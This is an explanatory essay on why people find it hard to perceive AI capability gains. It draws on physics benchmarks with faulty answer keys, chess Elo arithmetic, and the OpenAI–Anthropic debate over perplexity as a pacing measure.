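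People don't always prefer the most capable model. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that users' preference votes measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how well a model handles long tasks with real consequences. It also cites evidence that some companies privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. According to Surge AI, which runs human evaluations, some users complained that GPT-5 was stiff and robotic when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. They may have been right about its manner, but their complaints are weak evidence about whether it could do harder work.

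Experts can rank models quite well on tasks they still do better than AI. For *EuroExec* (2026), experts spent more than 4,000 hours evaluating six models on 413 questions about the kinds of business decisions European executives face. They gave Claude Fable 5 an average of 4.14 out of 5, GPT-5.5 3.91, Claude Opus 4.8 3.78 and the open-weight model GLM-5.2 3.41. Even the best models solved only about half of the questions by a generous standard, while human experts solved over 90%.

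Graders found much smaller differences between the leading models in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026). Forty-seven people scored open-ended answers in six subjects by comparing them with experts' reference answers. All 28 pairs of the top eight models counted as equivalent, to within five percentage points. The graders scored a weaker group of models far lower, so they weren't simply careless.

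The top eight may have been equally good on these questions, or the method could have hidden a difference between them, because a grader who uses an expert's answer as the standard may have no way to reward a better one. The contrast with *EuroExec* hints at the second explanation, though the studies used different questions, graders and models.

### When the answer key is wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this limit in theoretical physics. It contains 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists, each with an answer that is easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and the ability to write programs, got 49 right. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five systems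 tested got 21.

Astra's answers to several more problems were initially marked wrong because they didn't match the experts' answers. When the experts rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and all of Astra's disputed answers turned out to be correct. The first marking underrated the strongest system, and probably by more than it underrated the weaker ones, because a faulty answer key lowers a system's score only on problems the system solved correctly.

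Some of the weaker systems' errors would have been obvious to an expert, such as using formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem, while Opus's errors were subtle. As models improve, an expert thus needs more time to find the errors, and a reader from another specialty may find none. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

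Older tests have the same problem on a larger scale. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) audited the 230 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Of 98 questions on which the AI's answer had been marked wrong, it found the benchmark at fault in 86 and the AI in only 8. After correction, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. Without correction, progress would have seemed to stop at about 63%, because even a perfect physicist would have been marked wrong on the 86 faulty questions, except where an answer happened to match the benchmark's mistake.

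Rechecking only the answers that the key rejects could inflate scores, because it misses wrong answers that the key accepts. This is less of a worry for *TheoPhysEval*, because an expert and an AI are unlikely to arrive independently at the same wrong number. But some experts used AI to help solve their problems, so the two answers weren't always independent.

Despite Astra's near-perfect score, AI working alone hasn't made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues suggest that AI agents lack taste in problems and are poor at switching to a simpler question when the original proves too hard, though they base this on experience and conversations rather than measurements. People may have raised the standard for AI again, since physics has long selected students by their ability to solve set problems, and other skills looked more important once AI could do that. If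 so, they probably had good reason, because choosing problems was always part of a physicist's job.

### What chess players could notice

Chess is the clearest example of how improvement can continue after people can no longer perceive it. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. The table applies this formula to two people playing steadily improving chess programs.

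| Program's rating | Score of a club player rated 1500 | Score of a champion rated 2850 |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 91% | Over 99.9% |
| 1500 | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 1900 | 9% | 99.6% |
| 2450 | 0.4% | 91% |
| 2850 | Under 0.1% | 50% |
| 3250 | Under 0.1% | 9% |
| 3650 | Under 0.1% | 1% |

Each player's results change fastest when the program is at about that player's level. As the program's rating rises from 1100 to 1900, it goes from easy to nearly unbeatable for the club player, while the champion still beats it almost every time. If the program improved at the average pace at which chess programs moved through the human range, the champion would see the same change 36 years after the club player.

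Programs kept improving after they reached the champion's level. On rating lists based on games between programs, the best is now at about 3600, some 700 points above Rybka's rating in 2006, though the gain is approximate because the lists use different opponents. In the table, the champion's score falls by only 8 percentage points as the program's rating rises from 3250 to 3650, even though the stronger program would score 91% against the weaker one.

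Strong chess players could still notice changes in style. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero played 100 games against the program Stockfish, winning 28 and drawing the rest. Grandmasters admired how readily it gave up pieces for a lasting attack. They had the complete games to study, and their years of training let them see why the sacrifices worked. A beginner who lost to both programs could not have told which was stronger.

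### Making progress visible again

Matches between AI systems can measure progress that games against humans would miss. AlphaGo's successor beat it 89–11, which implies a lead of about 360 Elo points. Games against a top human player such as Ke Jie could hardly have measured that gap, because he would have lost to both systems. Even matches between AI systems can stop revealing differences in strength, though. The best chess programs draw so often from the normal starting position that organisers of computer tournaments start games from unbalanced positions.

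Mathematics has a different solution. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step by computer, so people who can't follow a proof can still trust that it is correct, provided they understand the statement and trust the checker. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem among those that AI agents solved in 2026. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Even laypeople can tell that it was hard, because so many mathematicians had tried to solve it. They would learn much less from an equally difficult proof of an obscure result, and the supply of famous problems is limited.

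Judging practical results takes even less expertise. A patient can tell that a treatment worked without understanding it, and an investor can follow a company's revenue. But such results arrive late and depend on more than AI's ability, including regulation and how quickly people adopt the technology. They could show that progress has continued, but not when it happened.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

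In November 2026 OpenAI proposed perplexity as a measure that needs no human judge. Perplexity reflects how well a model predicts the next token in text it wasn't trained on, and the text itself supplies the right answers. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. On a collection of OpenAI's own code, the logarithm was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

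Pachocki expects perplexity to stay informative after ordinary benchmarks saturate, and wants AI companies to agree on perplexity levels that they won't pass until they can monitor their models better. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman described perplexity as "our closest approximation of model IQ".

No model can predict text perfectly, so perplexity also has a floor, and nobody knows how low it is. Suppose it is 0.6, and each generation of models halves the distance to it. Starting from 1.0, the values would be 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65, so the gains would keep shrinking. Pachocki acknowledges this and expects smaller gains in perplexity near the floor to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence. If he is right, someone who watched only perplexity would see a slowdown during the most important advances.

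Anthropic's chief science officer answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan calls pretraining loss, which is essentially the same measure, an excellent research tool. But it measures the model before reinforcement learning, so it misses whatever the model learns at that stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's version of the capability index.

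| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points on the index, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is not the most capable. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound.

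Perplexity would also have been a poor guide to the pace of progress. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although capability rose a great deal. By contrast, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, but measures of capability haven't sped up to match, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Researchers disagree about the reason for this recent mismatch.

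Developers could also game a limit based on perplexity, as Kaplan warned, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text. They still think the limit would do some good alongside other measures.

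Kaplan would rather combine a capability index with tests of whether models can evade monitoring and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. The index covers more of what people care about, but someone has to keep writing harder questions with correct answers. The physicists found this difficult, and METR also struggles to do it for long tasks. Perplexity doesn't require such questions, but it leaves out much of what makes a model useful. With either measure, people still can't see directly how far AI has moved beyond them.

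### Why laypeople and specialists might disagree

These findings suggest that progress seems fastest when AI is at about the level of the person judging it, and slower once AI passes that level. None of the studies above tested this directly. If it is right, laypeople should have noticed the biggest change when chatbots began to write fluently and answer everyday questions, while specialists should notice their biggest change years later, when AI starts to solve the problems they work on.

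Pachocki's account of 2026 fits this. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before one of them suddenly began to solve many. He writes that it "felt deeply surreal" for colleagues who had once worked in mathematics to see questions they had long thought about answered one after another. Someone who used the same model to write emails might not have noticed any change. The LEAP panel offers weaker support. Superforecasters and experts raised their estimates of AI's effect on society while the public hardly changed theirs, but these were forecasts, which reveal little about what people had noticed in the models.

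The pattern is likely to be less tidy for two reasons. First, people can often recognise good work that they couldn't have done themselves, as the physicists did when they went back to their own calculations after seeing Astra's answers, so the peak may come somewhat above the judge's own level. Second, laypeople hear from specialists. When a famous proof makes the news, many people may feel that AI has leapt ahead even though their own chatbot seems the same.

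Researchers could test this inference directly by showing unlabelled answers from successive models to novices, professionals and leading experts in the same field. If it is right, novices would stop preferring the newer model first and leading experts last.
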